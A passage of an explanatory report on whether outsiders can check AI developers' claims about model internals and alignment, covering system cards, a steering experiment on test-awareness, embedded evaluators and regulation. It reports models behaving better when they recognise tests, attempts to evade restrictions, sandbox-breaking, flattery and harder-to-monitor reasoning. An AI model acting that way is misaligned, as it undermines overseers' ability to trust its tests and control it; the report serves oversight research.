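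The finding did not change Anthropic's overall rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, rates the model's alignment risk as "very low", the same as that of Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. Alignment risk means the risk of serious harm from a model that acts against its developers' intentions. Most of the evidence in the card's summary concerns behaviour. It includes an automated audit, in which AI models put Opus 5 through many invented situations and score what it does, and monitoring of its use inside the company, which caught attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. The analyses of internals appear under "Reliability of this assessment", next to tests of whether the model hides dangerous abilities, and are mainly used to show how far Anthropic can trust the behavioural results.

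Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers all its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, attributes the change to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The change was not based on anything Anthropic found inside a model. The rating was still "low" three weeks later in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

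The newest card is for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was in a test. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Anthropic lists interpretability, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing as its four sources of evidence.

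Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each card in his newsletter, worries that the way Anthropic combines such evidence could let a company dismiss each small change and keep using an argument after it has stopped being credible. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he writes that Anthropic argues for low alignment risk through a list of claims and reports only how the new model changes them. Mythos 5.2's greater abilities weakened two of the eight claims, but Anthropic kept its conclusion because it thought the conclusion had more support than it needed. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the rating.

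Two of OpenAI's most important disclosures about GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are based on what the model does and writes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates it Critical for cybersecurity, the company's highest level, because with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Evidence from internals could hardly lower a rating that depends on ability. OpenAI also reported that Astra's chain of thought, its written reasoning, was substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Reading the chain of thought is a way to catch a model planning something harmful, so the added difficulty weakens one of OpenAI's safeguards and makes evidence from internals more valuable.

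Google has given outsiders less to assess. In late 2025 it published only a brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, as Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.5*, while Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 ran to about 150 pages. That year, Google DeepMind described interpretability as one of several techniques that can make monitoring and other safeguards more effective, and its interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. A developer that makes few claims about its models' internals is less likely to be misread, but outsiders also have little to check.

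### One claim, followed through

Anthropic investigated whether Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, behaved well partly because it recognised tests. It found that the model behaved somewhat worse when it was less aware of being tested.

Anthropic's researchers used steering. They located the model's internal representations of being in a test, inhibited them, and ran the tests again. About eight pages of the card describe the experiment, covering the automated behavioural audit, tests of deception and of flattery, scenarios in which the model acts as an agent, and a test of biology knowledge.

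According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, inhibiting the representations led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour in the audit. The model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model). Other tests showed limited effects.

Anthropic offered two explanations for the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model helps with 2 of 100 harmful requests in the ordinary test and 5 of 100 after the researchers inhibit its awareness of being tested. The model may hold back because it thinks someone is testing it, in which case it might help with about 5 in real use. Or thinking "this may be a test" may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case a real criminal's request would trigger the same thought and the model would still help with only 2.

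Mowshowitz objected that the second reading shouldn't be very hard to test. One way would be to measure how active the representations are during real attempts at misuse. If they are as active as in the tests, the figure of 2 is the better guide, and if they are barely active, 5 is. Anthropic has the model's weights and the collection of real users' conversations that such a test requires.

The inhibition may also have been incomplete. Mowshowitz reports that steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but seemed to have little effect on its unspoken awareness. If so, the model may still have recognised many of the tests after steering, and the true effect could be larger than measured. Anthropic had to estimate unspoken awareness indirectly because nobody can count it by reading transcripts.

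An outside researcher with the weights could, for example, inhibit an unrelated direction by the same amount to see whether any disturbance makes the model less careful. She could also look for the representations with different example texts and check whether the result holds. Without the weights she can't run these tests, even with every number in the card, because steering changes activity that customers never see. The public can judge whether the argument makes sense but has to trust the measurements.

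The finding weakened Anthropic's own evidence, since it suggests that the tests made the model look slightly safer than it is. It also shows a legitimate use for an uncertain method, since even an incomplete account of Opus 4.6 was enough to show that Anthropic's audit might be too optimistic.

### What outsiders can repeat

Outsiders can often repeat a behavioural test. OpenAI (2026) corrected its figures for Astra on HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations, after finding that it had set up the earlier evaluation incorrectly. Anyone paying for access to Astra could have run the same questions and noticed a discrepancy. A similar mistake in an analysis of the model's internals would probably go unnoticed unless someone inside the company found it.

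Open models are a partial substitute, because outsiders can use them to learn whether a method works in general. Google DeepMind has released sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models, and Anthropic has released code for tracing circuits in open models. Researchers found the interpretability illusions described earlier by studying BERT, GPT-2 and other models with public weights. But an outsider who repeats the Opus 4.6 experiment on an open model learns only about that model, which may have no comparable representation of being tested or may store it in a different form.

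Developers also publish much of this research themselves. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) present a new technique for finding the concepts a model is ready to put into words, and use it to audit models for hidden problems. The paper appeared in July on Anthropic's research site and lists Anthropic as the only affiliation. Like other outsiders, journal reviewers wouldn't have had the model weights, but they could have asked for missing controls before publication.

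Other outsiders can study the cards as documents. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that the aim was to assess transparency and verifiability, not the models. This kind of study can show which claims lack evidence, but not whether the evidence given is correct.

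Outside evaluators who test models before release have usually had limited access too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days through the same kind of interface that customers use. METR (2026) discloses that it was unpaid and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit. METR looked at whether the model might speed up AI research and did not try to judge its alignment. Such an arrangement would not let METR confirm a finding about the model's internals.

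### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Both spoke of giving evaluators access like an employee's. If they meant this literally, an evaluator could herself run an experiment such as the one on Opus 4.6.

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations soon set out conditions for making the arrangement credible in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company, and disclose how much access they had.

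Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, did not meet the second condition. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Anthropic also pays for the work. In October, Anthropic moved closer to the pledge. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", and METR will publish its risk assessments.

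OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have published their terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the other two.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Main terms |
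|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor for it | METR can question versions of the model saved during training, and read transcripts and monitoring records |
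| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from December; unpaid; no publishing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |

Goodfire, an interpretability company, was the only organisation OpenAI brought in specifically to analyse internals. The people who would most like to know whether a claim about internals is true, such as regulators and the public, are not the main readers of Goodfire's work. The company's aims include monitoring training runs and debugging, and Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that helps fix a model is badly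 placed to audit it.

The terms give assessors less access than employees have. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access it requests. If employees outside an approved list contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

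Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four. Its publisher is suing OpenAI, so the magazine isn't a neutral observer, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. The article also reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had only six days on site and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

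Evaluators also need to be free to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

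In October OpenAI also dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for their contact with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. If other employees believe it, they may tell evaluators less.

Outside scrutiny has already cast doubt on one of Anthropic's official conclusions, though not one about model internals. In November, METR estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. Days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and said that using it did not double the pace of research, the threshold in the company's own policy. Mowshowitz argued that METR's estimate ruled out such confidence, although the estimate concerned a newer internal model. He reports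 that the day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in an investor filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### Do published failures rule out selection?

The finding about Opus 4.6 counts against the idea that developers publish such work only to look good. Nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered that its audit might be too optimistic, so nobody could have forced the company to admit it. The same is true of the claim that Mythos 5 was aware of its transgressions. OpenAI reported, while it was trying to sell Astra, that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. A company that only wanted to reassure people could have left out all three.

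These disclosures show that the companies don't hide everything, but they can't show how much is missing. If a developer ran 40 analyses of a model's internals, found something troubling in 20, and published only five of those along with the 20 harmless results, readers would see a seemingly candid report in which a fifth of the findings were troubling, when the real share was half. No evidence suggests that any developer does this, but readers of a system card couldn't tell if one did.

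Selection doesn't require bad faith either. Researchers tend to write up the analyses that gave a clear answer, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Haiku. Security is another reason to leave things out. Mowshowitz noted that Google and Anthropic both described tests in their late-2025 reports without giving the results. The choice of what to monitor also matters, because a program that monitors features linked to deception won't flag a problem that nobody thought to look for.

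To show cherry-picking among such findings, Hinns and colleagues would need the rejected alternatives and the criterion for choosing, and only the developer has these. An embedded evaluator could get the alternatives by asking for a list of every analysis the company ran for a card, including those it dropped. Two of OpenAI's assessors already plan similar disclosures about their own work. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and Apollo will list the questions it could not assess.

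## Have interpretability findings been presented or read as more than they show?

A developer can make a model look better understood than it is by publishing findings selectively, describing a sound finding too broadly, or leaving readers to do so. The best-documented dispute about this concerns the paper in which Templeton and colleagues extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, reviewed it on LessWrong in *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024) on 21 May 2024, the day Anthropic published it. He admired the experiments but was beginning to suspect that Anthropic's approach to interpretability "might be better explained by safety washing than practical safety work".

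### Ten predictions

Sixteen days earlier, Casper had published ten predictions about the paper, with a probability for each. *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a page on the play-money betting site Manifold, lists them all.

| What Casper thought the paper might do | Probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether the texts that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | yes |
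| Turn selected features up or down and watch the output | 95% | yes |
| Show a selected example of a useful kind of task, such as debugging | 80% | yes |
| Adapt a model to a new task through its features, and beat existing methods | 20% | no |
| Show that a model running through an autoencoder loses abilities absent from the autoencoder's training text | 20% | no |
| Find and remove a harmful behaviour present in that text, as well as rival methods can | 25% | no |
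| Find and fix a problem absent from that text | 5% | no |
| Detect unusual inputs, such as attempts to trick the model, from the autoencoder's errors | 15% | no |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances applied through its features | 10% | no |
| Make edits that nobody had picked because a suitable feature turned up | 5% | no |

Casper had said beforehand that the first three would not show whether sparse autoencoders could compete with other techniques, which was what he wanted to know. He gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and took off p points for each thing it didn't do, where p is the probability in the table:

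score = (0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) − (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = −0.74

The score equals the number of items the paper achieved (3) minus the number Casper expected (3.74), so the paper fell short by less than one item. If the items were independent, his probabilities gave about a one-in-three chance that it would achieve none of the seven harder ones. The score is therefore weak evidence that the paper underperformed, and his case depends much more on his other objections.

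### The objections, the replies and what happened next

Casper's main objection was that Anthropic had shown hand-picked successes. He calls these "streetlight demos", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, for example, the researchers found the feature first and then showed what happened when they turned it up. In a comment under his post, Casper described a harder test, in which researchers would try to use an autoencoder to make a list of changes taken from someone else's study.

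Readers also found problems with the labels. Aaron Scher, another commenter, looked at a feature for AI as a threat to humanity and noticed that some texts plainly about that subject barely activated it. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* describes the opposite problem with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. A label taken from the strongest examples hides both problems. If a company used such a feature as an alarm, a high threshold would miss relevant text and a low one would flag a lot of irrelevant text.

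Anthropic has since done more systematic work. In its August 2024 *Circuits Updates*, it described ways to test how interpretable its features are, though it asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague might mention at a lab meeting. Its March 2025 experiment, in which teams had to find a hidden objective without knowing what it was, came closer to what Casper wanted because the teams couldn't choose an easy target. On the betting page, people could bet on whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten items within a year on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The page's creator settled the question as "no" in June 2025 after inviting counterarguments, but presumed the answer without reviewing the literature.

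Another commenter, Zack Davis, asked why steering didn't count as a practical use. Casper answered that engineers already had many ways to change a model's behaviour, and Anthropic hadn't shown that autoencoders did the job as well. He conceded that a fair comparison would be hard, since an autoencoder takes a lot of computing power before anyone can use it. In October 2024, Anthropic measured how steering affected results on standard tests in *Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024). Moderate steering could change a model's scores for social bias, but some features also affected kinds of bias not covered by their labels. Others made the comparison Casper had asked for. The 2025 benchmark *AxBench* found that prompting steered a model better than autoencoder features did, and Google DeepMind's probes detected harmful intent better than those features.

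Casper also complained that Anthropic didn't take part in peer review, which might have caught omissions such as the paper's failure to mention Bolukbasi and colleagues' interpretability illusion. This has partly changed. Sharkey and colleagues, who include Casper, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and researchers from Anthropic, published their review of the field's open problems in a peer-reviewed journal in September 2025. The Claude 3 Sonnet paper went onto a public preprint server in May 2026, two years after its release, but preprint servers don't review papers for correctness.

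One of the paper's headline results was that sparse autoencoders "produce interpretable features for large models". Casper objected to the wording of such broad claims, calling them motte-and-bailey arguments, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The modest claim here is that many of the features people inspected made sense. A hurried reader may take away the bold one, that the method makes large models interpretable.

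Cody Rushing replied that Anthropic's team had been clear about the limits of its work. In the paper, the researchers said they could not evaluate the results properly and doubted whether their measures captured what they cared about. Casper accepted that the team had done a good job of stating what remained to be done, but he still complained about what the public and people in government hear, since few of them read that far.

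His last objection was to the publicity, since Anthropic and its staff promoted each new result on social media and a *New York Times* article appeared alongside the paper. Chris Leong defended some of this publicity, arguing that eye-catching results draw people into the field. He also thought it was important in itself to test whether the method worked on a larger model, which only a company with such a model could do. He added that outsiders could run many of the missing experiments later.

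Ryan Greenblatt found this team's research useful but thought others had systematically overrated it, and that the team could do something about this. He considered overrating especially harmful in a field that aims to detect subtle and dangerous failures. His concern applies whatever anyone's motives, because people who trust a safety method more than its results justify may stop looking for the failures it misses.

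Leong later softened his criticism of Casper and said he would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress within a year on evaluating how robust its approach was. By May 2025 Anthropic had published the steering tests, the hidden-objective experiment and the checks on its circuit graphs. This was much of what Leong had asked for, and the results exposed weaknesses in the method.

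### From a research result to the US Senate

Casper also wrote that the way Anthropic presented its work seemed to have led Andreessen Horowitz to make a false claim in a policy memo. The venture capital firm was campaigning against restrictions on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify.

Martin Casado, one of the firm's partners, made this claim to a US Senate forum in his *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, dated 6 December 2023. He argued that open-source software is safer because so many people inspect it. He then addressed the objection that AI models are black boxes whose reasoning nobody can explain, saying that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". He didn't name the advances or cite any research.

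The firm had already told President Biden much the same in an open letter, which McNamara (2023) described as recent in *Open Source AI*, a blog post of 3 November. In the letter, the firm wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", a sentence quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* The firm repeated the sentence in its *written evidence on Large Language Models* to a House of Lords committee, presumably before the committee published its report on 2 February 2024 (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, 2024).

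All three documents predate the Claude 3 Sonnet paper by at least three months, so that paper can't have prompted the claim. An earlier paper might have. In October 2023, about a month before the letter, Anthropic announced that a sparse autoencoder could recover readable features from a single-layer language model. But the firm that made the claim never said which advances it meant, so the connection is only a guess based on timing.

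If the October 2023 paper was the source, the firm would have had to assume that what works on a one-layer model works on the models people actually use, that a list of features explains how a model reaches its conclusions, and that a model people can explain is safe to release. The October result supported none of these assumptions, but an official reading the letter couldn't see that because it gave no reference to check.

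Nanda wrote that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that nobody could reasonably have misread the research that way. According to the website If Anyone Builds It, Casado later acknowledged that the statement wasn't true. The site accompanies a book that argues against building superhuman AI, so it isn't a neutral source. John Carmack, a programmer who signed the letter, said he hadn't proofread it and that the claim was clearly incorrect, but that he didn't care much about the issue. The site's authors say that, as far as they know, neither the firm nor the signatories have corrected the record with either government.

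In comments on Casper's post, Rushing and Nanda blamed the firm, and Nanda called its statement a barefaced lie. Casper found their points basically fair, but still thought that when officials come to believe interpretability is solved, people should ask where they got the idea. He expected researchers' broad claims to be part of the answer. Another commenter suggested that researchers write with hostile readers in mind. Such writing might have helped with a careless reader, but probably not with a firm that had a political reason to overstate the research.

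### Headlines and limits

Researchers' wording can differ considerably between a headline and the detailed results. In a May 2024 *New York Times* article, Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability work, mentioned many remaining challenges but said that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". He was probably referring to the fear that the method wouldn't work on large models, but a reader unaware of that could think he meant the scariest thing about AI. Casper acknowledged that the article also included useful criticism.

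In the abstract of their May 2026 preprint, Templeton and colleagues write that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous ways to tell whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. The 2024 version listed its key results at the start and discussed the problem of evaluation near the end.

Numbers can also mislead. Anthropic (2024) wrote in June that it had found "tens of millions" of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. But Templeton and colleagues had reported that about 65% of the 34 million features in their largest autoencoder never became active on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that did. Some of the others might respond to rarer text, but nobody can say what a feature stands for until it is active on something.

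Amodei still used the larger figure a year later, writing in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in this model. He added that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so by his estimate Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them. The share is closer to 1% if only the features that became active count.

Amodei also wrote that a year earlier nobody could trace the thoughts of a neural network, and "today we can". Elsewhere in the essay he says that Anthropic has found only a small number of circuits, by hand. Lindsey and colleagues, whose work he was describing, had satisfying insight into only a minority of the prompts they tried. He was more careful about the hidden-objective experiment, claiming only that several teams succeeded and some used interpretability tools productively. That is accurate, but he didn't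 mention that the successful teams could also search the training data. He did say that there was still a gap between theory and practical value.

Titles can also lead readers to conclude too much. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a paper on Claude's "global workspace", a phrase borrowed from a theory of human consciousness. According to that theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The paper's technique finds concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A reader who knows the theory could take the title to mean that Claude is conscious, which is a much larger claim.

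Claims that models are opaque can also be overread. A Tech Policy Press commentary on the industry's "black box" language agrees with Amodei that developers don't understand the inner workings of their models, but objects to treating everything a model does as mysterious. When a model writes something unethical after an unethical prompt, for instance, people know roughly why, because models respond to text by producing similar text.

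### The field's record

Hendrycks and Hiscott extended Casper's complaint about one team to the whole field. In their account, interpretability techniques have excited people and then disappointed them for a decade, beginning in 2015 with images meant to show what single neurons respond to. The images were often too strange to interpret unless someone had picked the good ones. By May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott judged the returns from interpretability to be "roughly nonexistent". They thought the field's funding and attention should depend on this record rather than on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders.

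Some of Hendrycks and Hiscott's evidence is weaker than they suggest. They write that saliency maps (heat maps) barely changed when researchers randomised a network's layers, but in the test by Adebayo and colleagues that was true of only some methods. Hendrycks also has a stake in the question. He and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons, and his group helped to develop it.

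Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford, defended the field three months later in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), which he drafted for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic. He argues that studying networks' internals has often led to better models. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus built a record-breaking image classifier with the help of a new way to see what a network responded to. Potts also credits interpretability research with improvements to more recent designs.

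On safety, however, Potts largely agreed with the sceptics. He wrote that the field had not come close to its goal of making AI safer and that he had no success story to offer. His example was from 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large-scale behavioural testing for now and invest in interpretability for the longer term.

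Nanda, who had defended Anthropic in 2024, reached a similar view. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several, because he doesn't expect current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, to produce highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself a big convert to probes, which he described as simple, boring and effective.

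These verdicts date from 2025, and Anthropic has since used features in a practical safety assessment. Its steering experiment on Opus 4.6, which cast doubt on a behavioural audit, probably comes closest to the success story Potts was missing. But in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that reading transcripts through features remained unwieldy, and that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other details irrelevant to safety. For Opus 4.6, the researchers narrowed the search by comparing contrasting prompts, which means they already knew what they were looking for.

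### Does "safetywashing" fit?

Casper used "safety washing" for research that wins a company credit for safety without showing that it makes anything safer. Two months later, in July 2024, Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used the term more narrowly in *Safetywashing*, a study of AI safety benchmarks. They use it for misrepresenting improvements in a model's general ability as progress on safety.

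Their method compares two rankings of the same models. They combine each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score, then check whether the models' scores on a safety benchmark put them in the same order. With n models, and d the difference between a model's two ranks, the usual formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with model ability, so a company could improve its result on such a benchmark just by training a more capable model. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, four of them differ by one place. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

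Their measure can't settle the dispute about Anthropic's paper, because it needs a safety score for many models, and Templeton and colleagues studied one model and reported no such score. It could also pass a score that reveals nothing about safety. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks were about as easy to label as features from trained ones, so a score for ease of labelling may have little to do with a model's ability and therefore pass the test.

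The narrower definition fits some of Potts's examples better. The 2013 image classifier was a gain in ability, and a company that presented such a gain as progress on safety would be safetywashing as Ren and colleagues define it. Potts didn't do this, since he distinguished gains in ability from gains in safety and advised the field to rely less on safety to justify its work.

Casper's version of the charge concerns motive, though he said only that he was starting to wonder about it. His evidence was the selected examples, the broad claims and the publicity. All of it would look the same if Anthropic's researchers sincerely believed their work would make AI safer and were excited about it. In October 2024, Anthropic published a steering study with unflattering results about its own technique, which is easier to explain if they were sincere.

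## Which of these failures could recur in frontier developers' interpretability claims?

The law requires lenders to explain why they refuse credit. Frontier developers publish findings about their models' internals voluntarily, so the failures seen in credit and insurance won't necessarily recur. Some of the conditions behind those failures are absent for frontier developers, but others are stronger.

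### What the rules require

Five sets of rules or promises apply to frontier developers now or will soon. None requires evidence from a model's internals, judging by their texts or by lawyers' and journalists' summaries.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest. A company can follow the code to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, or show this another way. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later. The relevant part of the code, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

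Companies that sign the code promise to evaluate their models with at least "state-of-the-art" methods. The examples in Measure 3.2 include "Q&A sets, task-based evaluations, benchmarks, red-teaming" and model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. Interpretability isn't among the examples, but other provisions leave room for it:

- Appendix 3.4 gives evaluation teams "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits", which includes a model's internal activity. Outside evaluators should get adequate access on the same terms.
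- Appendix 1.3.3 counts "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of serious risk.
- Appendix 3.2 commits developers to techniques that "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations".

The commitment on deception probably creates the most demand for interpretability. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, more tests of the same kind won't reveal this. Anthropic inhibited Opus 4.6's representations of being tested, which is a fairly direct way to estimate how much recognising tests changes its behaviour. Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, but OpenAI reported that Astra's had become harder to monitor.

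California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lets the developer publish them in its system card. The sections on developers' duties don't mention interpretability, and they let developers choose their assessment methods.

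Those sections do bar any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", unless the statement "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A company would probably break this rule if it invented a finding about its model's internals to show that the model couldn't escape control. A sincere overclaim would probably be lawful if the company had reasonable grounds for it. The sections don't settle whether a developer misleads people by publishing only its harmless results.

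New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended version aligns with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it probably treats interpretability the same way.

Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes similar rules on transparency reports, which a developer may publish "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act goes further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor gets access to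 all necessary materials.

An auditor who checks compliance doesn't need to check whether a feature means what the developer thinks it means. If the company's own safety framework relied on evidence from the model's internals, she would have a reason to check that too.

The heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which is specific to model internals.

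Findings about a model's internals have little legal weight. A bank that admits gender affected its decisions may be admitting that it broke the law, whereas a developer that reports a troubling feature faces no comparable penalty. Even under the EU code, the risk levels a company uses to decide on a release must refer to what a model can do, and may also refer to its inclinations. Developers therefore have less to lose than lenders by publishing unfavorable findings, and less to gain by faking favorable ones. This would change if regulators began to accept findings about internals as a reason to allow a release.

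### How likely is each failure to recur?

The ratings below are judgements about whether outsiders will get a misleading picture, intended or not. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

| Pattern | Condition behind it in earlier cases | Does the condition hold now? | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among several adequate explanations | Many explanations pass the same test, and the provider chooses one | Yes | Likely |
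| An approximation whose error hides what matters | Errors fall on a small group of cases and barely affect the average | Yes | Likely |
| A model that behaves differently under test | The model can tell a test from ordinary use | Yes for behaviour, but only research models have shown it for internals | Possible |
| An explanation that persuades whatever its content | Readers have nothing to compare it with | Probably | Possible |
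| A provider who picks the method while the audience can't check | The provider controls access to the model | Mostly | Likely |
| A disclosure that becomes a box to tick | The law requires a disclosure but sets no standard for its content | No | Unlikely for now |

### Several explanations that all pass

A lender can choose among LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations because each is defensible. Interpretability researchers have a similar choice. In Mahale's study of GPT-2, reasonable analyses of the same behaviour usually disagreed.

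Suppose a developer would rather publish the second most common description in that study, which 28.5% of the analyses with a result produced. If each new analysis is a random draw from these, the chance that at least one of k analyses produces it is

1 − (1 − 0.285)^k

This rises from 81% after five analyses to 97% after ten. The team needn't be dishonest, because it might just stop when it gets an answer that makes sense. Real teams don't pick their settings at random, and Mahale studied only one small model, so the figures only illustrate how little effort a search could take.

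Frontier developers have an advantage over lenders because they can test a finding by intervening in the model. These tests rule out bad explanations, but Méloux and colleagues found that in tiny networks more than one explanation can pass them.

The choice of analysis may matter less for simple claims. Many analyses could support the claim that a model has a representation of being tested, whereas an account of exactly how it decides to refuse a request may depend on the settings. A developer could check this by running several analyses and reporting how many agree. Without that information, readers can't tell how many other analyses would have disagreed with the one they see, so this failure is likely to recur.

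### Errors in the cases that matter

High overall fidelity can hide a surrogate's errors about a small group of applicants. The behaviour that worries people in frontier models affects an even smaller share of cases. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company detected attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. An explanation of the model that was wrong about all of these could still be right about more than 99.99% of outputs.

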